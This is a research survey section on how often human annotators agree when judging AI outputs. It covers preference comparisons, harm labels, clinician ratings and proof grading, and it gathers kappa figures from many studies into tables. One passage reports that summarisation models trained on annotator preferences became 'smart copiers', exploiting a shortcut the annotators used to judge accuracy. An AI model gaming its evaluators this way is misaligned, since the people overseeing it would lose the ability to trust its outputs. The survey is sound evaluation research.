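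Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% that guessing would produce. Kappa was 0.50 (roughly 75% raw agreement) for reports on law and regulation, 0.48 (74%) for science and technology, 0.37 (69%) for daily life and 0.35 (67%) for the arts. These raw percentages assume that two experts would agree about 50% of the time by guessing.

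The experts' task was hard because the researchers had already discarded reports with evident factual errors, muddled citations or incoherent reasoning, and kept the two best reports on each question. This removed many of the cases that checking alone could have settled. Other parts of the procedure favoured agreement. New experts had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of practice pairs, and the researchers reviewed any batch of labels with a kappa below 0.4.

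Lv and colleagues also describe the topics with high agreement as more verifiable. Both studies therefore give limited support to the idea that people agree more where answers are easier to check. Neither study measured verifiability separately from agreement, so the explanation could have been fitted to the results. The differences are also modest, at about 8 points between law and the arts and 15 between the top and bottom of HREF's list.

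Agreement varies more across studies of narrower judgments. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time, barely above chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of conversations about dementia care, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. Three experts who compared simulated answers to social surveys for *AlignSurvey* (2025) had a kappa slightly above 0.60. Preferences about dementia care don't seem obviously easier to agree on than preferences about research reports, which suggests that the choice of pairs and the instructions matter a great deal.

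### Putting the rates on one scale

The agreement rate depends heavily on how ties are treated. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' responses to the same 80 questions. Two people agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third possible answer, and 81% of the time when the calculation left out every case where either person declared a tie.

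The table below uses kappa's formula to put the raw agreement rates on a common scale. The chance rates assume that people use every option equally often, except for HREF, where Lyu and colleagues measured how often a random choice would match. The last six rows give kappa as published.

| Source | Whose choices | Options and ties | Chance | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
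| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Two authors | Four, no ties | 25% | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Author and annotator | Four, no ties | 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Two annotators | Four, no ties | 25% | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Two, ties left out | 50% | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | Two, ties left out | 50% | 77% | 0.54 |
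| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | Two, ties left out | 50% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training annotators | Pairs from rankings, treatment of ties unclear | 50% | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two other annotators | Pairs from rankings, treatment of ties unclear | 50% | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | Two, ties and weakest preferences left out | 50% | 63% | 0.26 |
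| Zheng and colleagues | Two annotators | Two and a tie | 33% | 63% | 0.45 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two annotators | Two, ties left out | 50% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Lyu and colleagues | One annotator and three others | Two and a tie | 48% | 67.0% | 0.36 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two annotators | Two | 50% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts | Two, no ties | 50% | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Annotators | Three labels | – | – | 0.52 |
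| *AlignSurvey* | Experts | Two, treatment of ties unclear | – | – | Just over 0.60 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | Five-point scale with a tie | – | – | 0.27 (weighted) |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Annotators | Difference between two ratings | – | – | 0.39 (weighted) |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 pairs | Annotators | Six-point scale, no ties | – | – | 0.49 (weighted) |

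The last row comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, who had annotators compare HelpSteer2's responses directly.

The safest comparisons are between rows from the same study. The two early OpenAI projects on summaries can also reasonably be compared, since both used Reddit posts. After correction for chance, the researchers in the two projects agreed about equally well (0.48 and 0.46), although the raw figures were 61% for Ziegler and colleagues and 73% for Stiennon and colleagues. The annotators' figure rose from 0.28 to 0.44, and better training and selection may have brought them up to the researchers' level. However, the summaries came from different models, and choosing the best of four is a different task from choosing the better of two.

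Correcting for chance does not remove the effect of ties. Chance-corrected agreement among Zheng and colleagues' annotators is 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without, because leaving out ties excludes the pairs that someone found too close to call, about a third of the comparisons. If the annotators had been forced to choose, and had tossed a coin whenever they wanted to declare a tie, they would have agreed on 81% of the remaining two-thirds and half of the other third, or about 71% overall. That is almost exactly the rate for deep-research reports, where experts did have to choose. The ten-point difference between the two studies may therefore be no evidence that reports are harder to judge than chatbot responses.

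The share of ties also varies. Ties made up 4.9% of labels in HREF and about 26% in MultiPref. On SciArena, a website where researchers compare AI-written answers to questions about the scientific literature, 8% of 20,832 votes were ties and another 3% were "both bad" (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, *SciArena*, 2025).

HREF's rate needs a different adjustment because it compares one person with the majority of three others, and a majority is usually steadier than one person. If every pair were equally contested, 67% agreement with the majority would mean that two individuals agree about 62% of the time. If some pairs were obvious and people guessed on the rest, two individuals would also agree 67% of the time.

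The weighted kappas are on a different scale because they give partial credit for near misses. They also depend on how researchers filter the data. In Wang and colleagues' data, the raw value was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those labels were far apart. It rose again, to 0.878, when they excluded pairs whose average preference was close to zero. This filtering may be a sensible way to prepare training data, but it selects for agreement, so the higher figures don't show how often people agree.

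The table does not correct for how different the responses were. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed on 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. These figures convert to 0.30 and 0.60, a range that covers most of the rows. The same people applying the same standard can therefore look like poor or good judges, depending on how similar the responses are. It is also risky to infer a trend over time from the table, because as models improve, more comparisons will be between two good responses, and agreement could fall even if people judge as well as before.

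### Do experts agree more than crowdworkers?

Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other far more than the annotators did, but they had designed the task. Three later studies offer a fairer test. Each took votes from a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better response. Each also asked experts to judge some of the same pairs. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang and colleagues, 2024) covered general conversations, *VisionArena* (2024) covered conversations about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) covered programs that the judges could run.

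| Study | Two experts agreed | Expert and original user agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | 89.8% | 72.8% and 77.8% |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.4% | 73.8% and 83.1% |
| *VisionArena*, ties left out | 77% | 72% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 83.2% | 80.4% and 86.0% |

When the last column has two figures, each is for a different expert. Experts agreed with each other much more than with users in the first row, and slightly more in the third. The gap averages only about one point in the second row, and there is none in the fourth. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap in their study mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If so, the gap reflects a failure to check, which more knowledge or care can fix.

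The earlier model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect if we let the two judges differ in accuracy. With accuracies *p* and *q*, their agreement *A* satisfies

2*A* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

In VisionArena, 77% agreement between experts implies that each is right about 87% of the time. Their 72% agreement with users then implies that users are right about 80% of the time. However, the user asked the question and might reasonably prefer a response that an expert would not. The figures also rest on only 100 comparisons, too few to be confident about the five-point gap in agreement.

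Expertise doesn't guarantee high agreement either. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with each other no more than trained annotators did, and the experts judging deep-research reports reached only 71% agreement. MultiPref should allow a more direct comparison of experts and crowdworkers, because two of each labelled every pair, but the published kappa of 0.268 combines all four annotators. The evidence so far suggests that experts agree more than non-experts when one response contains errors that non-experts miss. Expertise seems to make little difference to agreement when the responses are close in quality or when everyone can see the results of running them.

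### Is agreement between individuals a ceiling?

Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained to predict these preferences. If they are right, their best model, which predicted 65.7% of the test pairs correctly, had little room to improve.

A model can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose that in every comparison, 84% of people prefer the same response. Two people chosen at random will agree 73% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular response will match 84% of individual choices and every majority verdict. Lv and colleagues scored their model against the majority of three experts. One of those experts, picked at random, would have matched the majority about 86% of the time, though this figure is inflated because the expert's own vote counted toward the majority.

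Language models acting as judges sometimes exceed the supposed limit. In the study of persuasive arguments, two people agreed 56% of the time, but a model matched the majority of people 72% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 85% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. So people can disagree often even when their collective preference is fairly predictable. This makes low agreement weaker evidence that a judgment can't be checked, because people may share a standard that their individual judgments reflect only imperfectly.

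Preferences can also be predictable for shallow reasons. For HREF's questions without a supplied text, always choosing the shorter response matched the annotators' majority 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than another annotator did (59.5%). Models can learn from such habits. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' annotators seem to have used copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, and the models trained on their preferences became what the paper calls "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the original. Annotators preferred these models' summaries to ones written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text.

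## How often do people agree on what is harmful?

Published kappa values for agreement on harm labels range from close to zero to 0.83. The highest value is well above the unfiltered agreement rates for preference comparisons. Much of the variation comes from how clear-cut the examples are and how tightly the instructions define harm. Some of it arises because researchers ask annotators different questions but call all the answers harm labels.

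### Clear cases and borderline cases

In *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. They gave the prompts to 15 models, with and without an added instruction to be safe, and three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 responses as safe or unsafe. All three agreed on 92% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.83. About a fifth of the responses were unsafe, so the annotators didn't agree this often just by calling nearly everything safe. The published figures imply that when one annotator called a response unsafe, another agreed about 86% of the time.

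The prompts were extreme by design, so the annotators mostly had to judge whether the model had gone along with the request. They had to apply written guidelines instead of their own beliefs about safety, and the researchers had revised these guidelines over several rounds to settle edge cases. The kappa therefore measures how consistently three trained people could apply one set of guidelines, which other people might not accept.

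*Paved with True Intents* (2026) covers much harder material, prompts that a strong automated safety filter had misclassified. More than one person labelled 225 of them, and kappa was 0.55 with a four-point harm scale reduced to two categories. A classifier trained on the new labels still did slightly better than one trained on the same prompts' original labels, scoring 0.811 rather than 0.800 on F1, a measure that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms.

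Agreement between people and a language model shows a similar but smaller difference. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in South Asian languages, kappa between human annotators and GPT-4o was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. Agreement among people also depends on which model wrote the responses. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators varied more in how harmful they found responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet models than responses from GPT-4o.

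In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied harms to disabled people, many of which are hard to spot. They gave three models 175 prompts and had four people with experience of disability judge the responses. Some of the harms are physical, such as when a model tells a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Others come from how a response treats disabled people. For example, it may pity them, or it may ignore a disability where it matters, which the researchers call erasure.

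Each of the 525 responses was labelled harmful or safe by two of the four annotators. The two disagreed on 143 responses, or 27%. They agreed that about 67 were harmful, so when one annotator saw harm, the other saw it only about half the time. Kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, apparently depending on which two annotators labelled the responses.

Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (a kappa of 0.09) and erasure (0.18). The figures for single categories are rough, as only 33 responses came from prompts about pity and 30 from prompts about erasure. But the pattern makes sense, because anyone can recognize a physical danger such as a hot pan, while judging pity depends on a response's tone and on what disabled readers find demeaning, which varies among them. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the low agreement, since these annotators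 also had expertise in areas such as accessibility and AI testing.

### Whether something is harmful, how severe it is, and which response is worse

People can agree on which of two responses is more harmful and still disagree on which responses count as harmful. Suppose two annotators rank 100 responses in the same order, from most to least harmful, and one labels the worst 30 as harmful while the other labels only the worst 10. They would agree on every comparison between two responses, but because their thresholds differ, their harm labels would conflict on 20 responses and their kappa would be only 0.41.

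Kim and colleagues had all four annotators rate how harmful each prompt was, from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.63. One annotator's median rating was 2 and another's was 4, yet they put the twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This doesn't show that they ranked the individual prompts alike, because category averages are steadier than ratings of single prompts. The similar order is also a little surprising, because each annotator tended to give the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability.

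Agreement on severity was lower, with alpha between 0.43 and 0.56. The annotators rated each prompt as mild, moderate or severe on how urgently it needed a response, its legal consequences, and the harm to a person. The researchers kept these ratings separate because they can differ for the same prompt. For example, dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences, and denying someone the right to vote may put nobody in immediate danger.

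Asking which of two responses is worse avoids the problem of where to draw the line, but it leaves open whether either response is acceptable. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made in their red-teaming conversations. They examined about 4,200 responses that a crowdworker had judged to be the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, in that the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse. (The audit gives a similar share, 45%, for the preferred responses in BeaverTails, another public dataset.)

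A crowdworker can therefore judge every comparison correctly and still mark many harmful responses as preferred. High agreement on such comparisons would not show that people can recognise a safe response.

To test their own sorting, Chehbouni and colleagues labelled 400 conversations a second time. Kappa was 0.50, which corresponds to about 70% raw agreement, so roughly 120 conversations changed category. The totals barely moved:

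| Category | First labels | Second labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 184 | 183 |
| Harmful | 162 | 170 |
| Acceptable | 54 | 60 |

The second column adds up to 413, so at least one of the published counts must be wrong. Even so, labels like these seem good enough to estimate how much of a dataset is harmful, because disagreements in one direction mostly cancel those in the other. They are much less reliable for judging any particular conversation.

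Two of the disputed conversations show that annotators can disagree for different reasons. In one, the model said it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational. One annotator called this harmful and another called it acceptable, and more time or care might not have settled the disagreement. In the other, the model mentioned a stereotype about gay people and then said it didn't understand the question. One annotator called the response harmful and another called it unhelpful. Both labels fit, so the annotators may have disagreed only because the categories overlap.

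### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

A harm label can describe a user's prompt or a model's response to it. Mishra and colleagues compared the two kinds of label, using responses from seven models to prompts that their original sources had already labelled. A language model and two human annotators labelled a sample of 1,050 responses. The prompt labels matched the language model's labels 62.8% of the time and the two annotators' labels 61% and 57% of the time. On the full set of 41,944 responses, which only the language model labelled, the prompt and response labels matched 50.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06.

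The two sets of labels can differ even when people agree on what is harmful, because one set describes the prompt and the other describes the response. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and the model declines, the prompt is harmful and the response is safe. About 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, while fewer than 4% of the responses were harmful, so even perfect labels could have matched only about 51% of the time. The published counts also imply that about 97% of the harmful responses followed a prompt with a malicious label, which makes the two sets fairly consistent. The smaller sample had a higher match rate partly because harmful responses made up about 16% of it.

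Two of the four sources used prompt labels to mark prompt injection rather than harm. Prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions, whether or not its aim is harmful.

Whether a prompt leads to harm also depends heavily on the model. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. Agreement about prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well people would agree about responses. In *DisaBench*, agreement was 0.63 for prompts and 0.31 for responses, but these figures are only roughly comparable because the annotators rated prompts on a five-point scale and gave responses a yes-or-no label.

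### Do clinicians agree?

Clinicians might agree more than crowdworkers because they have relevant training and often deal with the consequences of bad advice. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users with serious mental health problems or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations. The clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which is a broader question than whether it was harmful.

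The announcement doesn't give the share of responses that clinicians found desirable, so the 71 to 77% agreement rate is hard to interpret. It would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if they approved of half the responses, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved of 80%.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical questions, physicians judged whether responses met written criteria. OpenAI reported agreement between physicians of 55 to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found disagreement on 22.5% of cases. This is less disagreement than OpenAI's figures imply, presumably because the rate was calculated differently. Disagreement was 26% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30% for those about seeking more context.

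Physicians said that the response met the criterion 77% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was therefore just under 0.4 overall, and when one physician said a response failed a criterion, another agreed only about half the time. Disagreement on this scale also occurs outside AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched 75% of the time overall, but only 48% in borderline cases.

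Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about those in between. This is partly true by definition, because the analysis used the same judgments to measure both quality and disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This may be because physicians recognise when the medical evidence is unsettled but fill in missing details about a patient in different ways. Better information might therefore make some of these judgments easier to check, but the effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

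Two studies of mental health responses reached very different results. In one, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30. This measure is close to 1 when ratings vary mainly because the responses differ, and close to 0 when they vary mainly for other reasons. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and highest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

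On one of the eight aspects, the psychiatrists agreed less than would be expected by chance (alpha = −0.20). This can happen when some annotators consistently give higher ratings than others. The psychiatrists' average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different approaches, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. The study included only three psychiatrists, so it shows that experts can differ this much, but not how often they do.

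In contrast, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found an alpha of 0.77 among clinicians judging how chatbots handled suicide risk. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations in five respects, and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and the most serious failing determined the rating.

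The detailed form probably helped, but the studies differ in other ways. Bentley and colleagues used whole conversations instead of single responses, their clinicians all worked for the same company, and the clinicians received feedback on their agreement while rating. A detailed form can also produce agreement by settling in advance what counts as harmful. A psychiatrist who thought the form gave good scores to the wrong behaviour could apply it perfectly and still think the verdict was wrong.

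The table gives agreement between people on harm and related judgments. The measures differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Source | Judgment | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Whether a response to an extreme request is unsafe | Fleiss' kappa | 0.83 |
| Bentley and colleagues | How well a chatbot handles suicide risk | Alpha | 0.77 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Whether a response is harmful | Cohen's kappa | 0.66 |
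| Kim and colleagues | How harmful a prompt about disability is | Alpha | 0.63 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Whether a borderline prompt is harmful | Kappa | 0.55 |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Whether a response is acceptable, unhelpful or harmful | Cohen's kappa | 0.50 |
| Kim and colleagues | How severe the harm is | Alpha | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical response meets a criterion | Kappa, estimated from published rates | Just under 0.40 |
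| Kim and colleagues | Whether a response about disability is harmful | Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.31 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of a mental health response | Intraclass correlation | 0.09 to 0.30 |

Chance-corrected agreement on preference comparisons ranged from 0.12 to 0.62, so harm labels are not consistently easier or harder to agree on than preferences. The type of case and the instructions seem to matter more to agreement than whether the question is about harm or preference.

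### When a model agrees with people better than they agree with each other

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots support people's ability to shape their own lives, for example by leaving important decisions to the user. Each response started with 10 points and lost some for each fault on a list. To check the scores from OpenAI's o3 model, the researchers had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses, with about five people per response. Alpha was 0.32 between one person's scores and the average of the others', and 0.58 between o3's scores and the average person's.

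o3's scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or reordered the list of faults (alpha was about 0.9). As with preference comparisons, a consistent judge can match a group's overall view better than the group's own members do. But a consistent judge can also repeat the same mistake, so these results don't show that o3 was right more often than the crowdworkers.

The average can also be wrong. If most crowdworkers like a chatbot that confidently makes a decision for the user, a model with the same preference will match them better than an expert who sees the problem. Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth here, and they tended to side with o3 when they looked at cases where it and the crowdworkers disagreed. This is better evidence in o3's favour, but they had designed the scoring, so it mainly suggests that o3 applied their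 standard as intended. Other language models agreed with o3 and with each other (alpha 0.72 to 0.80), which might reflect similar training as much as accuracy.

Automated judges can disagree about harm too. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) ran three widely used safety classifiers on the same responses and found pairwise kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. On questions about financial crime, Google's ShieldGemma flagged fewer than 1% of responses and the Allen Institute's WildGuard flagged 23%. On questions about explosives, ShieldGemma flagged 34% and WildGuard 24%. ShieldGemma has policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, none of which obviously covers fraud, so much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of harm. Human annotators can disagree for the same reason when their instructions leave the definition open.

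## Is agreement on mathematics and code really higher?

Agreement is higher for some judgments. A program that checks proofs gives the same result every time, and people nearly always agree on whether a final answer matches a known one. Experts who read a written proof agree about 90% of the time on whether it is valid, which is well above the usual rate for preference comparisons. But when they grade a research-level proof or say what is wrong with it, their agreement falls to about the same level as for preferences.

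### What a machine check leaves to people

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a program can check every step. Everyone who runs the checker on the same file gets the same result, so there is no disagreement to measure. People can still disagree about whether the formal statement matches the question they wanted to answer.

Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. This can be written as "for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime". If the writer forgets the words "greater than *n*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*. Lean would accept the one-line proof, which would be valid but have no bearing on whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

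A model can produce a valid formal proof of a statement that is weaker than the intended one, or different from it, and an expert then has to spot the mismatch. This is one reason *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used human experts instead of Lean to mark AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems.

One of the benchmark's problems shows that ordinary language has the same difficulty. An ordering of the numbers 1 to *n* is alternating if it goes up and down by turns, and it has a descent wherever a number comes just before a smaller one. The problem asks for a proof that the number of alternating orderings equals the number of orderings with no descents, minus the number with one, plus the number with two, and so on. For *n* = 2, the ordering 12 has no descents and 21 has one, so the sum is 0, even though there is an alternating ordering. Taken literally,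 the claim is false for every even *n*, and for some odd *n* it has the wrong sign. The marking guide gives full credit to a proof that corrects the statement and establishes the corrected version. Nobody could have proved the literal statement in Lean. An expert can work out what the problem must have meant, but two experts might work it out differently.

*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and reports which steps hold. Experts evaluated it by reviewing the students' proofs and the Lean code. They recorded separately whether each translation was faithful to the student's proof and whether the system's verdict was accurate. The two judgments can differ, since an unfaithful translation may still produce the right verdict.

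Test suites have the same limitation and some others. They check a program only on chosen inputs, so it can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Tests can also be too strict, for example by requiring a particular error message that the task never mentioned. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge models' fixes for real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Running those tests again would have produced the same wrong verdicts, so their consistency was no evidence that they were accurate.

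### Comparing an answer with a known one

People don't need a program to reach very high agreement if someone has already settled the answer. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, collected research-level problems from mathematicians, who then graded AI models' solutions to their own problems. To test the grading, several people independently graded solutions to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 comparisons between two graders. Besides giving an overall grade, they marked eight statements about each solution as true or false:

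| Statement about the solution | Agreement between two graders |
|---|---|
| It reaches the correct end result | 93.7% |
| It shows understanding of the problem | 81.5% |
| It makes useful progress | 75.9% |
| It cites invented facts | 74.4% |
| It contains a conceptual error | 74.0% |
| It contains a calculation error | 70.4% |
| It shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| It contains incorrect logic | 66.7% |

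The same graders marked all eight statements about the same solutions, so differences in expertise or material can't explain the 27-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Graders had a sample solution beside the model's answer and could check the end result largely by comparing the two. They could also mark the statement about the end result "not applicable" if a problem had no definite result or nobody knew it.

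These rates aren't corrected for chance. If graders marked a statement true half the time, 93.7% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.87 and 66.7% to a kappa of 0.33. If they gave one answer more often than the other, both kappas would be lower. The rates also leave out every comparison in which someone chose "not sure" or "not applicable", which raises agreement just as leaving out ties does for preferences. Comparisons on the same question tend to go the same way, so 18 questions is a small sample.

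Annotators can also agree closely on known answers outside mathematics. *LaoBench* (2025) tests language models' knowledge of Lao, including questions about culture and the school curriculum. Three annotators independently chose the correct answer to 500 questions, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.87. The benchmark's developers had reviewers revise or discard ambiguous items, which probably raised agreement.

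However, a correct answer doesn't establish that the reasoning behind it is sound. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, checked the full proofs behind models' correct final answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. In *IMProofBench*, models' scores on follow-up questions with definite answers had a correlation of only 0.51 with their grades for the main proof. Annotators with an answer key can therefore agree almost perfectly on whether the final answer is right, but that is easier to judge than the reasoning people care about.

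### Reading a proof

Someone has to read a proof to find out whether its argument works. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 annotators label more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All 13 had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs had two annotators, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Since annotators called 43% of all proofs correct, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.80.

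Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, found nearly the same rate of agreement on university-level problems. Two annotators with doctorates in mathematics or similar qualifications agreed on 89.4% of 180 solutions when deciding whether to accept them. Kappa was 0.77, clearly above most published values for preference comparisons, which are between 0.25 and 0.60.

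Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from their 90.4% agreement that each annotator is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate. They also traced most of the disagreements to errors in the proof that one annotator had overlooked. If every mistake is a missed error, all the mistakes fall among the proofs that annotators accept. Five wrong labels in every 100 would then mean that about 12% of the proofs an annotator calls correct are flawed. The 12% figure is more useful than the 5% to a developer who wants to know whether an accepted proof can be trusted.

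The annotators also had substantial help. Their guidelines specified how many omissions a correct proof could have, and they often had an official solution. They could decline to grade proofs that were too convoluted or outside their expertise, which removed some of the hardest cases. Partway through the project, they began to see a list of possible problems in each proof, generated by OpenAI's o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change afterwards in how often annotators agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts, which is some evidence that the lists didn't bias them. But two annotators who read the same list may still have caught, or missed, the same errors.

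#### Agreeing on the verdict but not the reason

Fang and colleagues asked annotators to record the first substantive error in every solution they rejected. When two annotators both rejected a solution, they picked the same step only 52.8% of the time, and steps no more than one apart 76.9% of the time. When they picked different steps, either the annotator who chose the later one missed or excused an earlier error, or the other annotator objected to a step that was fine. Two annotators can therefore agree that a solution is wrong but find different faults in it.

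Graders in Schmitt and colleagues' study also agreed less about what had gone wrong than about whether the result was right. The researchers attribute the variation across the eight statements to subjectivity, since one mathematician may find an idea insightful and another may not. This is a reasonable explanation for insight, but a calculation is either right or wrong, and graders agreed on calculation errors only 70.4% of the time. Some of them may not have checked every calculation, especially after finding a fatal mistake elsewhere. They may also have classified the same mistake differently, since the grading page invited them to write down their own conventions. Its example was to count errors with matrices as calculation errors and errors of theory as incorrect logic, but another grader could easily have used a different convention.

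Schmitt and colleagues traced some of the disagreements over the overall grade to a gap in the second grader's knowledge. A model would cite a published result, and the second grader, who didn't know that the result existed and applied to the problem, would mark the solution as wrong. The people who wrote the questions normally do the grading, and they should make this mistake less often.

A single reader can find a real flaw that everyone else missed. Fang and colleagues compared experts' verdicts with those of an AI model that reviewed every solution eight times. When none of the eight reviews reported an error, the experts still found a substantive one in 7.5% of solutions. When only one review reported an error, the experts found a substantive one in about 30%. Majority voting would have accepted all of these solutions. The eight reviews came from the same model and probably missed some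 of the same errors, but human readers with similar training may do so too.

#### Grades

The agreement rate falls when annotators use a longer scale, partly because there are more ways to differ. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two annotators gave each of the 48 resulting solutions a mark out of 7. Their marks were identical on 58% of the solutions and within one point on 85%, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.76.

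In a second exercise, a language model inserted the errors and two experts marked 50 of the solutions. They gave identical marks slightly less often, 51% of the time, but their marks never differed by more than one point, and the weighted kappa was 0.78. The share of identical marks is therefore a poor measure of how seriously people disagree on a scale like this.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for its dataset, ProofBench. More than one expert marked each solution in a subset making up 41% of the 435 solutions, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is easier when many solutions get similar marks, and even the strongest models earned 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems.

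Both studies used marking schemes that assigned points to each part of a proof. In ProofBench, a language model wrote the schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. The experts also compared their judgments in a calibration phase and decided how to handle unusual cases. Much of the agreement may come from this preparation rather than from any general property of proofs.

The mark a valid argument receives can depend on the marking scheme. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote two schemes for each problem. One allowed solutions to use standard advanced theorems without proving them, and the other, written for students on a particular course, penalised this. Under the first scheme, experts also had to distinguish an unexplained step (0.9 out of 1) from a small error that did not affect the rest of the solution (0.75). Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled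 their disagreements. The study's best-known figure, a correlation of 0.69, compares the experts' marks with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, so it does not measure agreement between people.

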